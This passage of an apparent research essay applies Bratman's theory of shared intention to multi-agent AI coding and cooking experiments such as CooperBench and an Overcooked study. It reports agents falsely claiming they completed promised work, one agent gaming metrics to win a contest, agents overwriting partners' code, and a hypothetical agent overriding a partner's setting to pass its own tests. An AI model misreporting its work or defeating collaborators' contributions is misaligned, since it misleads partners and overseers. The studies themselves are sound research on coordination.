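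Now suppose that A chooses 30, one of the options its plan had left open, and writes it into a settings file without telling B. B has never edited that file, so the version-control software finds no conflict and merges the two agents' work. A's tests also pass. But S(A) is now {30}, which shares no value with {60, 120}, so the subplans no longer mesh.

Subplans can stop meshing whenever agents fill in their plans. Adding a detail rules out some ways of doing the joint activity J, so it can shrink the set of ways that every agent's plan allows but can't enlarge it. Once that set is empty, the subplans can mesh again only if at least one agent changes something it had already settled.

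With three agents, it isn't enough to compare plans two at a time. Suppose agent C accepts a timeout of 30 or 120. A and B could agree on 60, B and C on 120, and A and C on 30, but no timeout suits all three.

Meshing plans may also leave part of the job undone. If neither agent has thought about the login page the service needs, their plans can mesh but lack means-end coherence, because they include no step for writing the page. If instead A plans for B to write the page and B plans for A to write it, their plans don't mesh, because they can't both be carried out.

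### Why the fit has to be intended

Two people can share an intention to paint a house before either has thought about colour. At that stage their plans overlap almost trivially, because they rule out so little. If they have already chosen clashing colours, they are like the travellers to New York who disagree about the train. Their plans don't have to fit until they need them to, so they can settle the colour any time before they buy the paint.

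An accidental fit shows no cooperative attitude and is also unlikely to last. A long task involves many choices, and each can remove the remaining overlap. Aiming at a fit gives agents a reason to check each choice against their partner's plans instead of relying on luck.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the intention to mesh a "bridge intention" because it extends the norms that govern one's own plans to the partner's. Suppose A intends that the subplans mesh and knows that B needs at least 60 seconds. If A decides to write 30, A's own intentions are inconsistent. Without the bridge intention, A can ignore B's requirement without being irrational. The philosopher Abraham Roth accepts that partners' plans constrain each other in this way, but doubts that an additional individual intention explains why. An observer doesn't need to settle this dispute, since on either view A should treat B's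 plans as limits on its own.

### Mesh as a consequence of responsiveness

In the 2014 account, Bratman derives the intention that subplans mesh from another intention. As Ludwig quotes the condition, each participant intends that they J by way of mutual responsiveness in subplan and action, "and so by way of sub-plans that mesh". The reasoning is roughly that participants who are responsive in the relevant sense adjust their subplans to each other's to keep J on course. While the subplans clash, they can't all succeed, so the participants still have something to adjust. Someone who intends to reach J through this process therefore intends to reach it with subplans that mesh.

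Intended mesh and intended responsiveness are therefore not independent tests. If B discovers the 30-second timeout and works out a new value with A, that is evidence of both, and counting it as two successes exaggerates the evidence. Actual mesh can still occur without actual responsiveness, because A and B might both choose 60 seconds without ever looking at each other's work.

An agent that intends the responsiveness Bratman describes must also aim at mesh, but an agent could aim at mesh without intending any responsiveness. Ludwig mentions saboteurs who agree not to contact one another during a mission, to reduce the risk of discovery. They act together but can't adjust to one another along the way. He takes such cases to suggest that mesh is more basic than responsiveness and should be restored to the account as a separate requirement. This seems right for AI agents too, since developers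 can give two agents a common plan and no way to communicate.

### How complete the fit must be

If mesh is basic, it matters how much of it people need. Bratman's 2014 account has the participants intend that their subplans mesh "all the way down". Ludwig points out that in a game of chess, the plans that have to mesh are those for playing chess. A plan to win doesn't frustrate any of these, so chess isn't a counterexample, even though one player's plan to win can succeed only if the opponent's fails. The same distinction applies to the contest between the three agents migrating one backend. The Rust agent could hope to win without any failure of mesh, but its search for favourable measures undermined the others' plans for holding the contest.

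Ludwig's more serious objection concerns ordinary mistakes. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They slightly misunderstand each other, and Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began, so Sue paints more than half. Their subplans didn't fully mesh, but they surely painted the house together intentionally. Bratman can reply that he offers only sufficient conditions. But Ludwig thinks mistakes like this are possible almost everywhere, so an account that requires perfect mesh might cover few of the activities it was meant to explain.

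It is hard to say exactly how much meshing a shared intention requires. Ruling out any plan to subvert the partner's contribution would exclude siblings who build something together while one occasionally sabotages the other to avoid being outshone. But requiring only that some subplans mesh would include cases with no shared intention. Ludwig imagines two mafia men in Miami, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Their plans mesh until they meet in a deserted lot, but they share no intention to go to New York. Ludwig settles for requiring something like an intention to agree on their roles, at least when they act, within a margin of error. In large programs, two agents' plans will almost always differ in some detail, so an investigator should give more weight to mismatches that would stop one agent from doing its part.

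### Agents designed to mesh

In the 1990s, computer scientists began to include the requirement that subplans mesh in their designs for software agents. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, set out a model called SharedPlans, which specifies in formal logic what agents must believe and intend in order to collaborate. They meant it as a specification for designers, not a program to be run directly.

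Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Each task has a recipe, a set of smaller actions and constraints that together amount to doing the task. Recipes can be partial, so Kate may decide on mushroom puffs before she knows how to make them. Dan doesn't have to know her recipe, but once their plan is complete, he must believe that she has one and can carry it out.

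The model uses two kinds of intention. An agent intends *to* do its own actions, which commits it to working out how. It also intends *that* certain things be the case, including that its partner be able to do its part. Kate's intention that Dan be able to make the lasagna doesn't commit her to planning how to make it, but she should avoid getting in his way and consider helping if he has trouble. The model also has an axiom that an agent never holds two intentions it believes to conflict.

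Suppose Kate and Dan have only one lasagna pan, and Kate is thinking of making spinach squares, which need the same pan. She knows that if she uses it, Dan won't be able to make the lasagna. That would conflict with her intention that he be able to make it, so she drops the idea and considers mushroom puffs instead. This is how the model produces meshing subplans out of ordinary individual intentions.

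Grosz and Kraus explain why Kate needs an intention about Dan's particular task. An agent that cares only about the joint result can leave its partner to make all the changes when their plans clash. If Kate intended only that they make dinner, she could take the pan and expect Dan to make spaghetti instead. Similarly, agent A could intend that the web service work and still set the timeout to 30, expecting B to rewrite its page.

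The axiom applies only to conflicts the agent knows about. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna contains mushrooms, she may plan to use all the mushrooms in the kitchen. To rule out such surprises, the agents would have to compute every way a partner might do its task, or constantly tell each other their full plans. Grosz and Kraus consider both impractical and let designers decide how much information agents should share, depending on how serious a clash would be. Their claim that the model ensures meshing subplans therefore holds only for known conflicts. The design ensures that agents intend their subplans to mesh, but whether the subplans actually do also depends on what the agents know. Two well-designed agents could still end up with the 30-second timeout if B had never mentioned its requirements.

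In other designs, the agents' subplans meshed without the agents intending them to. According to Grosz and Kraus, a rival model by Liz Sonenberg and colleagues achieved this by using plans that the designers had already made compatible. Language-model agents are in much the same position when their user has divided the work so that nothing can clash.

When Luke Hunsberger later built agents to the SharedPlans specification, he found that it committed them to reaching decisions together but didn't spell out how they should then update their individual intentions. Grosz and Hunsberger's *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* added a rule that agents may change their intentions about the group's activity, including details such as times and resources, only in accordance with a group decision. If the timeout is one of these shared details, the rule forbids A to set it alone, even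 to 60. Bratman's condition is less strict, since the subplans still mesh if A silently chooses 60. The rule lets the group delegate decisions, so A could choose the timeout alone if the group had made it part of A's task. A would still have to intend that B be able to do its part.

Designers who follow the SharedPlans specification build the aim of mesh into an agent, so they don't have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. This shows that Bratman's condition is precise enough to engineer, and that on the functional reading of intention a machine can satisfy it. But it is not evidence that language-model agents satisfy it, since they have no axiom that rules out conflicting intentions. Any tendency they have to fit their plans to a partner's comes from their training and the text in their context, and investigators have to test by experiment whether it exists.

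### Three grades of mesh

Such experiments can look for three things. The easiest to observe is the absence of textual conflict, meaning the software can merge the agents' edits. The second is joint executability, meaning some version of the program would carry out both subplans. This is mesh in Bratman's sense. The third is effort to restore the fit once it is lost, which is evidence that the agents intend their subplans to mesh. The timeout example shows that these three need not occur together.

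| What happens | Do the edits merge? | Do the subplans mesh? | Does anyone try to restore the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes 60 | Yes | Yes | No need |
| A writes 30 and B never checks | Yes | No | No |
| A writes 30, and B finds out and proposes 60 | Yes | Not until one of them changes its plan | Yes |
| Both write 60 on the same line, with different comments | No | Yes | No need |

Whether code merges cleanly is weak evidence of whether the agents' subplans mesh. Merge conflict rates in shared codebases mostly reflect how often agents edit the same lines.

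To test joint executability, an investigator first has to find out what each agent's subplan was, preferably from messages or notes the agent wrote before the merge. If the merged program passes good tests for both subplans, the subplans meshed, at least in the respects the tests cover, because the program is a way of carrying out both. A failure is harder to interpret, because A may have meant to write 60 and written 6 by mistake, in which case the subplans meshed and only the execution went wrong. To show that the subplans didn't mesh, the investigator has to show that no version of the program could have satisfied both.

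An investigator might test whether B tries to restore the fit by giving A a good reason to insist on a 30-second timeout after B has built its page around 60, and making sure that B can discover the change. B could ask A to reconsider, redesign the page to work with 30, or suggest a separate timeout for reports. Any of these would be evidence that B intends the subplans to mesh, even if the attempt failed, since the condition concerns what B is aiming at. But if B overwrote A's setting with 120 so that its own tests passed, it would be preserving its own subplan by defeating A's.

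## Whether agents' subplans mesh in shared codebases

Shared codebases are good for testing whether agents' subplans mesh because researchers can combine two agents' work and run the result. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *CooperBench*, using models from 2025. They wrote 199 small features for 12 open-source libraries, with an average of about 52 changed lines of code per feature, and grouped them into 652 pairs. In each task, one agent builds one feature of a pair and its partner builds the other.

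### Two agents with a feature each

Each agent works on its own copy of the library and can't see its partner's files. It can send messages at any time, which appear in its partner's context at the partner's next step. When both agents have finished, the researchers merge their changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all the tests. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

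The researchers chose features that touch the same code, and in 77% of the pairs, even their reference solutions to the two features conflict. But the researchers also wrote a joint solution for each group of features and checked that it passes all the tests. So the agents have at least one way to build both features, and they have to avoid ruling it out as they fill in their plans.

A single GPT-5 agent succeeded on 48% of the tasks, while pairs succeeded on 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47% and 26%. The paper's summary rounds the rates for pairs to 25%. Three weaker models also did worse in pairs. The gap between single agents and pairs was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

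In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each new agent adds another feature that must pass. But if features passed or failed independently, the two-agent result would imply success rates of about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, so larger teams seem to have had additional trouble fitting their work together.

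Some pairs may have failed only because an agent couldn't write its own feature. In the version of the paper for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues therefore looked separately at pairs in which each agent could build its feature alone. The best models still failed on roughly half of these. The tasks can be solved when the work is divided, since pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

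### Where to edit and what to build

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. Messaging significantly reduced the number of merge conflicts for four of the five models, but it did not significantly raise the success rate for any of the five.

The merging procedure helps explain why. When Khatua and colleagues used ordinary merging, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. The researchers then let the software keep both sides of a conflict and used a small trained model to resolve the trivial conflicts that remained. With this help, pairs reached 27.9% whether or not they could send messages. For GPT-5, then, a better merging tool could replace whatever the messages had contributed to success.

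Conflicts were less common when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, occurring in 29.4% of those runs and 51.5% of the others. Khatua and colleagues didn't assign agents at random to plan early, so the plans may not have caused the whole difference. But the difference appeared in seven of eight difficulty bands, so easier tasks alone don't explain it. In runs without conflicts, agents also sent more plans per question (2.04, against 1.31 in runs with conflicts) and mentioned specific line numbers more often.

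Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at spatial coordination (agreeing where each will edit) but poor at semantic coordination (agreeing what to build). Their main example comes from Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. One of its functions groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the list of inputs at the top of the function.

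The agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, almost all about files and line numbers. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 put both options into its own version. It then wrongly reported that the case option was on by default. Agent 1 had mentioned the correct default, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the merged program failed.

Agent 2's feature works equally well with either default, so its plan was compatible with Agent 1's until it picked a default it had no reason of its own to prefer. The same thing happened in the invented cache example, when one agent chose a 30-second timeout without saying so. The agents had avoided a textual conflict but hadn't checked whether one program could carry out both plans.

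However, Khatua and colleagues' instructions may have encouraged this. They told each agent "You must prevent any merge conflicts", and to do so by giving exact file paths and dividing files into separate line ranges. They didn't ask the agents to compare default values, or anything else about how the features should behave. They developed this prompt by adding instructions to fix failures they had seen with earlier versions. The agents therefore coordinated well spatially partly because they were told to. Their neglect of semantic coordination is more informative, since nothing in the prompt prevented them from discussing it and ten messages were plenty to do so.

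### Why pairs failed, and what the successful ones did

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | Share of failed runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it weren't |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or the pair never set up a promise that either could check |
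| Communication | 26% | The agents failed to share information or to answer each other's questions |

These causes have different implications for mesh. In one typical commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agents' announced plans may have meshed even though one agent didn't carry out its own. In a communication failure, such as when nobody answers the question "Which approach would you prefer?", the agents may never find out whether their plans mesh.

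Expectation failures are the strongest evidence against the idea that the agents aimed to mesh their subplans. In these cases, the agent had its partner's plan in context but didn't treat it as a constraint on its own. The agent may still have aimed to mesh its plan with its partner's but failed to work out what the partner's plan implied for its own code, and the hand-coding can't distinguish this from lacking the aim.

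One exchange shows how hard this is to judge. Agent A warned its partner not to add A's new identifier type to B's branch, because this would cause a merge conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's type. The merged program kept B's version, which lacked the curly braces that A's tests required. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes B as disregarding the warning and overwriting its partner's code, which a human colleague would find insulting. But merging software generally accepts a change without a conflict when both sides have made it identically. B may have been trying to prevent the conflict by copying A's text, as Agent 2 did in the Jinja case, and made a mistake in the copy. If so, B was trying to make the two branches' text match, but its version broke A's feature.

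Khatua and colleagues found three patterns among the more successful pairs that were largely absent from the failures, though all three were rare. In role division, the agents agreed who would do which part, and both confirmed it. In resource division, they split up files or line ranges precisely enough that their edits couldn't collide. In negotiation, one agent proposed complete alternatives and the other chose one before either began. Negotiation is the best evidence that the agents intended their subplans to mesh, since they chose between plans because of how they fitted together. Resource division is weaker evidence, because the agents were prompted to do it.

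### Newer models and a flawed benchmark

Pairs of newer agents have done much better. The benchmark's site, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 in May. The two agents now shared a Git repository, from which each could fetch the other's code. They succeeded on 51% of the tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent. Teams in which one agent led and combined the work reached 61 to 62%, but the lead's own plan could explain why their subplans meshed.

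Access to the partner's code seems to matter a great deal. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, pairs that could only send messages succeeded on 13 of 50 tasks, a single agent on 24, and pairs with a shared repository on 28. An agent that can fetch its partner's code can check whether the partner did what it promised, and so catch the kind of broken commitment that was common in the original experiment.

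In 32% of the GPT-5.5 pairs, both agents handed in exactly the same changes. CooperBench interprets this as too much synchronisation, with the agents copying from each other until both have one feature and neither has the other. Their plans would then match without meshing. But some of the identical versions are probably successes, in which both agents ended up with the same complete program. Only 13% of the pairs had different changes that merged cleanly. For the rest, the researchers tested either the version both agents had handed in or, after a conflict, the first agent's version alone. Since 51% of pairs succeeded, at least 38% must have done so with a version in which one agent had already combined both features.

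The benchmark also has flaws. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Relic* and excluded 183 of the 652 pairs because the tests required things that the specifications didn't settle. In one library, for example, an option is named "compress" in a specification but "compression" in the test. In one pair, the specifications contradict each other about whether saving an image should leave the file read-only, so no program can satisfy both. The original failures, including the 50 that Khatua and colleagues coded by hand, probably include some that coordination could not have prevented.

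But these flaws don't explain the gap between pairs and single agents. When Du and colleagues rescored GPT-5.5 on the remaining 469 pairs, both scores rose and the gap stayed.

| Model and setting | Tasks scored | Two peers | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, messages | 652 | 28% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, messages | 652 | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, shared repository | 645 for pairs, 652 for one agent | 51% | 56% |
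| GPT-5.5, shared repository, flawed tasks removed | 469 | 59% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard peer setting | 47 | 28% | 55% |

Du and colleagues also report the Opus 4.6 figures, which suggest that a newer model doesn't by itself close the gap. Pairs of Opus 4.6 agents succeeded on 13 of the same 47 tasks in the standard peer setting and 28 with the researchers' own system, Relic, while a single agent succeeded on 26. Relic makes the agents review each other's changes, combine them in one shared version and both confirm that version before submitting it. It also chooses many of their next actions with a fixed scoring formula, so the agents aren't responsible for all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and the gap may have changed since.

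### Whether the agents had a joint aim

The intention to mesh subplans is part of intending some J together, and it's doubtful that the CooperBench agents did that. Each agent saw only its own feature, and Khatua and colleagues describe its goal as getting that feature into the merged program. The prompt describes the partner as someone working on a different feature who might cause a conflict.

An agent that intended exactly what the prompt asked for, its own feature and a merge without conflicts, would negotiate line numbers carefully and ignore its partner's default values. This is roughly what happened in the Jinja case. On this reading, the agents lacked the joint intention that would have given them a reason to try to make their subplans mesh, so they failed an earlier condition of the theory than meshing.

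Separate assignments probably don't excuse the agents' failures, because human pairs worked under the same coordination constraints and still solved nine out of ten tasks, presumably because developers take it for granted that everything in a merged program has to work. GPT-5.5 agents also often produced versions containing both features once they could see each other's code, although each had been given only one. So an agent assigned one feature can still adopt the joint result as a goal. But separate assignments make failure hard to interpret, and CooperBench would be a fairer test of whether subplans mesh if both agents saw both specifications and knew that only a program with both features would count.

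In Relic, each agent still starts with one feature, but both must approve a single final program. That gives them a joint result to aim at, which may be one reason they did so much better than ordinary peers. Relic also adds reviews, working rules and a scoring formula, so we don't yet know how much of the improvement comes from the joint result.

### Changes that merge cleanly and then fail

CooperBench's score combines several kinds of failure. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) isolates the kind most relevant to whether subplans mesh, in which each agent's change works by itself and the two merge without a conflict, but the merged program breaks.

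They illustrate it with a shop's price list. One agent adds a cache of prices and changes the existing update function to clear a cached price whenever the real one changes. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a bulk update function that writes prices straight to the database. Each change is correct alone, but after a bulk update from 100 to 80, the merged program still shows the cached price of 100.

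To detect such cases, Xia and colleagues run one combined set of tests on the program with only A's change, with only B's change, and with both. They measure interference as the number of tests that fail with both changes but pass with each change alone. The tests have to be the same each time. When Xia and colleagues first tested each change only on its own feature, they got many false cases of interference, because a change that broke the other feature's tests on its own appeared to break them only after merging.

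With corrected grading, they studied 417 pairs of changes that human developers had made to Django, a large Python library for building websites. AI agents redid both changes in each pair without seeing each other's work. Only one of 834 runs showed any interference. The researchers had picked pairs whose human versions had been reviewed by developers, merged cleanly and passed their tests, so the tasks were unusually likely to fit together. Even so, the agents' work almost always meshed, in the sense of not interfering, although they couldn't have intended it to mesh with changes they knew nothing about.

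Xia and colleagues then built tasks in which two sets of code changes were unlikely to fit together. They took 12 existing helper functions in Django and had a script rename each one, add a required input or change what it returned. Meanwhile, an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The merged program showed interference in 105 of 108 runs (97%), even though the text merged cleanly. This figure is weak evidence of how often agents' plans clash in practice, because the researchers chose changes that would break the agent's code.

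Adding a short message that described the finished change recovered 89 of the 108 runs, or 82%. In an artificial version of the task with newly written helper functions, a message of about 130 tokens cut the average number of interfering failures from 2.50 to 0.04. In CooperBench, by contrast, thousands of words of conversation made no difference to success. The most likely explanation is that the messages in the Django tasks stated precisely what had changed, while CooperBench's agents mostly discussed where they would edit and sometimes reported things that weren't true. Xia and colleagues wrote their messages from the completed change, so they don't know whether working agents would write equally good ones.

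An agent that adapts its code after receiving such a message is treating the other change as a constraint on its own plan, which is part of what an intention to mesh requires. But it would presumably do the same after reading a notice in the library's documentation, and the "partner" here was a script that had no plans. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 can usually restore joint executability when it has the right information, but it doesn't test whether an agent would look for that information or offer it to a partner who needed it.

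### Swarms that keep to their own files

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents had much longer to develop ways of working together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours on their fantasy games, with a forum and a common repository. To add to the common code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal that includes the changes.

Anthropic used two measures of coordination. The first is the share of pull requests that the group had merged into the common code by the end. The second, code sharing, measures how much an agent works on files that other agents have also written. It is the average proportion of the agent's files that others wrote, with more weight on files where the agent wrote more. If p is the proportion of a file that the agent wrote, its score is the sum of p(1 − p) over its files divided by the sum of p. An agent scores zero if it wrote all of every file it worked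 on. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores 0.16/1.2, or about 0.13.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but these often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged fell steeply as groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes but kept largely to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high share of merged changes with relatively high code sharing, though sharing was fairly low with every model.

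The older models' results are clear evidence that their changes conflicted as text, but not that the agents had incompatible plans for the game, since two agents can add compatible features to the same lines. The agents' readiness to abandon conflicting changes is stronger evidence that they weren't trying to make their plans fit together. An agent with that aim would normally try to rework its proposal or settle the conflict with the other agent, at least when the change was worth keeping.

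Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview solved the problem of conflicts only "by hardly working together at all". This conclusion seems hasty, because human developers often take charge of separate parts of a program so that many people can work on it at once. It's unclear whether the agents meshed their subplans by working in separate files or avoided the need to mesh them.

### Whether dividing the files is a way of meshing

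By Bratman's definition, plans can mesh without interacting. Suppose agents A and B divide a program's files between them. Each way of building the program is then a pair (x, y), where x is the content of A's files and y is the content of B's. If A's plan restricts only x and B's restricts only y, any x that A accepts can go with any y that B accepts, so the plans mesh as long as each is possible by itself. Neither agent can stop the plans from meshing by filling in further details of its own files, so they don't have to check each new choice with each other.

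But dividing the files doesn't always divide the plans in this way. In the price list example, the cache works only if every function that changes a price also clears the cached copy. The first agent's plan therefore restricts what the second may write, even if the two functions are in different files. Dividing the files guarantees that the text won't conflict, but whether the program can carry out both plans depends on how the files interact.

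Whether subplans mesh also depends on what the joint activity J is. Every agent in a swarm might finish its own part of a fantasy game as planned, but one part uses gold coins, another uses barter, and there is no way to trade between them. Their subplans meshed if J is only to fill a repository with pieces of a game, but not if J is to make one coherent game, because no coherent game could have included all those parts as planned.

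A division of files can show that agents intended to mesh their subplans, depending on how it came about. Two painters mesh their plans if they agree that one will paint the front of a house and the other the back, but not if they are strangers who happen to start on different sides, even though the painted house may look the same. Agents likewise make their subplans mesh when they discuss who should own which file and settle how the files will connect. If each agent creates a new file because that is the easiest way to get a change accepted, they are only avoiding trouble. Anthropic's two measures would give the same results for both groups of agents.

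It also matters who divided the work. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, gave their teams a map of who owned what, so how well those agents' files fit together is no evidence about their intentions. Anthropic's baseline prompt left the division to the agents, while its other prompts prescribed types of team or put one agent in charge. Anthropic reports both measures averaged over all three, but it found that the choice of prompt made little difference, which suggests that the newer models tended to keep to their own files without being told to.

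To learn whether agents working in separate files take account of each other, investigators would have to look at what the agents read as well as what they write. If each agent wrote every line of its own file, code sharing would be zero, because it counts only authorship, but the agents could still be reading each other's files constantly to keep the connections working. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes a suitable log, which records the agent and time of every message, file write and file read. If agents mostly read the files that theirs depend on, and read them before making related changes, the separate files are probably part of a plan to make the code fit together.

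Sonnet 5's results are harder to attribute to avoidance alone, because its agents got most of their changes accepted while working in files that others had written. At least some of them must have fitted their text around other agents' work. But a merged pull request can still contain a function like the bulk price update, which breaks another agent's feature without touching its code. Anthropic's figures therefore show that the Sonnet 5 agents' text fit together, but leave open whether their plans for the game could all succeed. The tests that Xia and colleagues used would help. An investigator could test two agents' changes from the same period, first separately and then together, and see whether the agents repair the failures that appear only in combination.

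## Mutual responsiveness in action

The players in a string quartet begin with parts that the composer wrote to fit together, but they still have to listen to one another. If the violist slows down before a difficult passage, the cellist has to slow down too, or they will fall out of time even though nothing is wrong with the score. Agents whose subplans mesh also have to respond to one another, because one of them may run late, make a mistake or do something that the plan left open.

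### Adjusting to a partner and keeping J on course

Participants are mutually responsive in action when each adjusts its actions to the other's in ways that keep the joint activity J on course. In his 2022 lecture, Bratman says this responsiveness "tracks" the joint activity. The 2014 version, as Ludwig sets it out, also requires the responsiveness to be public and to work through each participant's intention in favour of J. A student who copies the violist's every change of tempo to learn from her, without caring whether anyone plays the quartet, would not meet this condition.

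One way to make the definition testable is to compare two actions agent B might take, b and b′. Suppose A would respond to b with a, and to b′ with a′. A is responsive to B if a and a′ differ. A's response tracks J if, after B does b′, a′ makes J more likely than a would. The responsiveness is mutual if B also responds to A in this way. An agent can misjudge which response will help, so a single bad adjustment doesn't show that it was aiming at something else.

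Tennis shows why it isn't enough for people to adjust to each other. In a warm-up, each player watches where the other is standing and hits the ball within reach to keep the rally going. In a match, they watch each other at least as closely, but each tries to hit the ball out of the other's reach. If the joint activity J is a long rally, only the players in the warm-up adjust in a way that supports J. A statistic that measured only how much one player's shots depend on the other's position could be just as high for the match as for the warm-up.

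Tennis opponents, like chess players, may share an intention to play the match, and some of their adjustments help the match proceed, such as waiting to serve until the other is ready. But their shots don't serve a shared goal, so an investigator has to specify J, the joint activity, before asking whether the players' adjustments track it, and the same applies to AI agents. The three agents that fought over a backend adjusted closely to one another's moves, but mostly to protect their own migrations.

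In his 2008 paper, Bratman attributes tracking to each participant's intention that they J. In the quartet, this intention puts the cellist under pressure to avoid a tempo that the violist can't manage. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement adjust to one another without such an intention.

### Fixed roles and changed surroundings

A team can also run smoothly without its members adjusting to one another. A worker on an assembly line may fit the same kind of door to every car, whatever the other workers are doing. If an agent's instructions give it a fixed role, the fact that it performs that role reliably is no evidence that it responds to the other agents.

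A harder case is an agent that reacts to what its partner has done to their surroundings. Suppose one agent cooks soup and another serves it whenever a pot is ready. The server's behaviour depends on the cook's, but the server might do the same if a machine had filled the pot, so its behaviour doesn't show that it treats the cook as a partner. It isn't evidence against a shared intention either, because people who act together often work this way too.

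To test whether an agent responds to its partner or only to the pots and chopping boards, an experimenter could keep the kitchen the same and change only what the partner is doing. Suppose the soup needs an onion and a tomato. In one run the partner walks towards the onions, and in another towards the tomatoes. An agent that responds to its partner should fetch the other ingredient each time, while one that reacts only to the kitchen would fetch the same ingredient in both runs.

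### A cooking team with one bad member

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) drew partly on Bratman's 1992 paper to study how a team adjusts when one member goes wrong. Four agents running gpt-5.4-mini played a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. Player 1 fetched onions, Player 2 fetched tomatoes, Player 3 took the slices to the pots, and Player 4 cooked and served. The team had three minutes to serve as many soups as it could. The agents could talk throughout, but the game kept running while they did.

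In three of the four conditions, hidden instructions made Player 2 misbehave in about 30% of the relevant steps. The researchers ran 30 episodes for each combination of the four conditions, three kitchen layouts and two sets of instructions about monitoring teammates, 720 in all. The table gives results under the milder monitoring instructions.

| What Player 2 did | Episodes in which a teammate directed a correction at Player 2 | Episodes in which one such message also described the problem | Output after the team noticed |
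|---|---|---|---|
| Broke its word, by agreeing to one task and doing another | 90% | 61% | Clear recovery |
| Invaded roles, by doing parts of its teammates' jobs as well as its own | 88% | 54% | Smaller, less stable gain |
| Disrupted the flow of work, by leaving ingredients on out-of-the-way tables | 97% | 31% | Little recovery |

The word-breaker was relatively easy to deal with because its teammates could compare its promise with what they saw in the kitchen. In 48.3% of their corrections, they changed their own plans instead of telling Player 2 what to do. For instance, one pointed out that the tomatoes were already in the pot and said it would serve.

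The disruptor was harder to understand, because the shortage appeared at the pots some time after Player 2 had left a tomato in the wrong place. Teams noticed something wrong after about 77 actions, compared with 47 for the word-breaker and 42 for the role-invader. In 64 of 90 episodes, they then repeated a request, such as to bring the tomato slice, without adding new information. Teams running Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3.5 also noticed the disruptor last and lost the most output to it.

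Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when a single message both names the culprit and describes the problem. Their evidence is fairly weak. With the word-breaker, episodes with such a message averaged 6.4 soups, compared with 5.9 for all episodes in which a teammate corrected Player 2. With the disruptor, the averages were 5.0 and 4.7. The disruptor may do damage that is harder to repair, however well its teammates talk about it.

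The high rates of naming Player 2 are also less impressive than they look. When a monitoring program detected possible trouble, the prompt required an agent to speak and to address one player by name. Each agent had only three teammates, and every soup needed Player 2's tomatoes. The researchers coded conversations only from teams with a misbehaving member, so there is no figure for how often teams corrected an innocent Player 2.

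The changes of course are better evidence of responsiveness. The speakers took account of what Player 2 had done and said they would do something different, and the team's output recovered. They were adjusting to a partner for the sake of the team's result. Some of these changes may have been smaller than they sound, because an agent that announced it would go and serve might have been Player 4 returning to its assigned job.

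The monitoring program checked for stalled pots, stuck players and repeated failures, and alerted an agent without identifying the problem, so the agents had to work out a response but didn't have to notice by themselves that one might be needed. Their prompts also assigned roles and instructed them to take over another role only when it had been idle for a long time and was holding up the work. Much of the ordinary coordination therefore came from the researchers' division of labour.

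Most importantly for Bratman's condition, Player 2 couldn't respond to its teammates, because its hidden instructions governed its actions whatever they wrote. The other three players adjusted to it. They could also have adjusted to one another, but Heo and colleagues didn't measure whether they did. The experiment therefore shows responsiveness in one direction but doesn't test whether it was mutual.

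### When looking for culprits makes things worse

The stricter monitoring instructions required agents to name the responsible player, state the problem and give a corrective order. They also listed role takeovers, broken promises and badly placed items as possible causes, the three ways Player 2 could misbehave. In teams where no player misbehaved, these instructions cut output from 8.0 soups to 5.0. According to Heo and colleagues, the agents mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure, and each unnecessary correction interrupted both the speaker and the player addressed.

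These agents paid more attention to one another but did worse at their joint task. The case is a cooperative counterpart of the tennis match, because the agents had a common end but their adjustments didn't serve it. They may well have been trying to serve it, so the result is stronger evidence that they failed to track the end than that they didn't aim to.

The same instructions seemed to help teams with a disruptor, raising their output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. But the paper's comparison of models gives an average of 4.7 for disrupted gpt-5.4-mini teams under the milder instructions, in which case the gain would be almost zero. The evidence for a loss in teams without a disruptor is stronger. The same comparison puts their usual output at 7.4 soups, so they would still have lost about a third of it.

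### Scoring coordination apart from success

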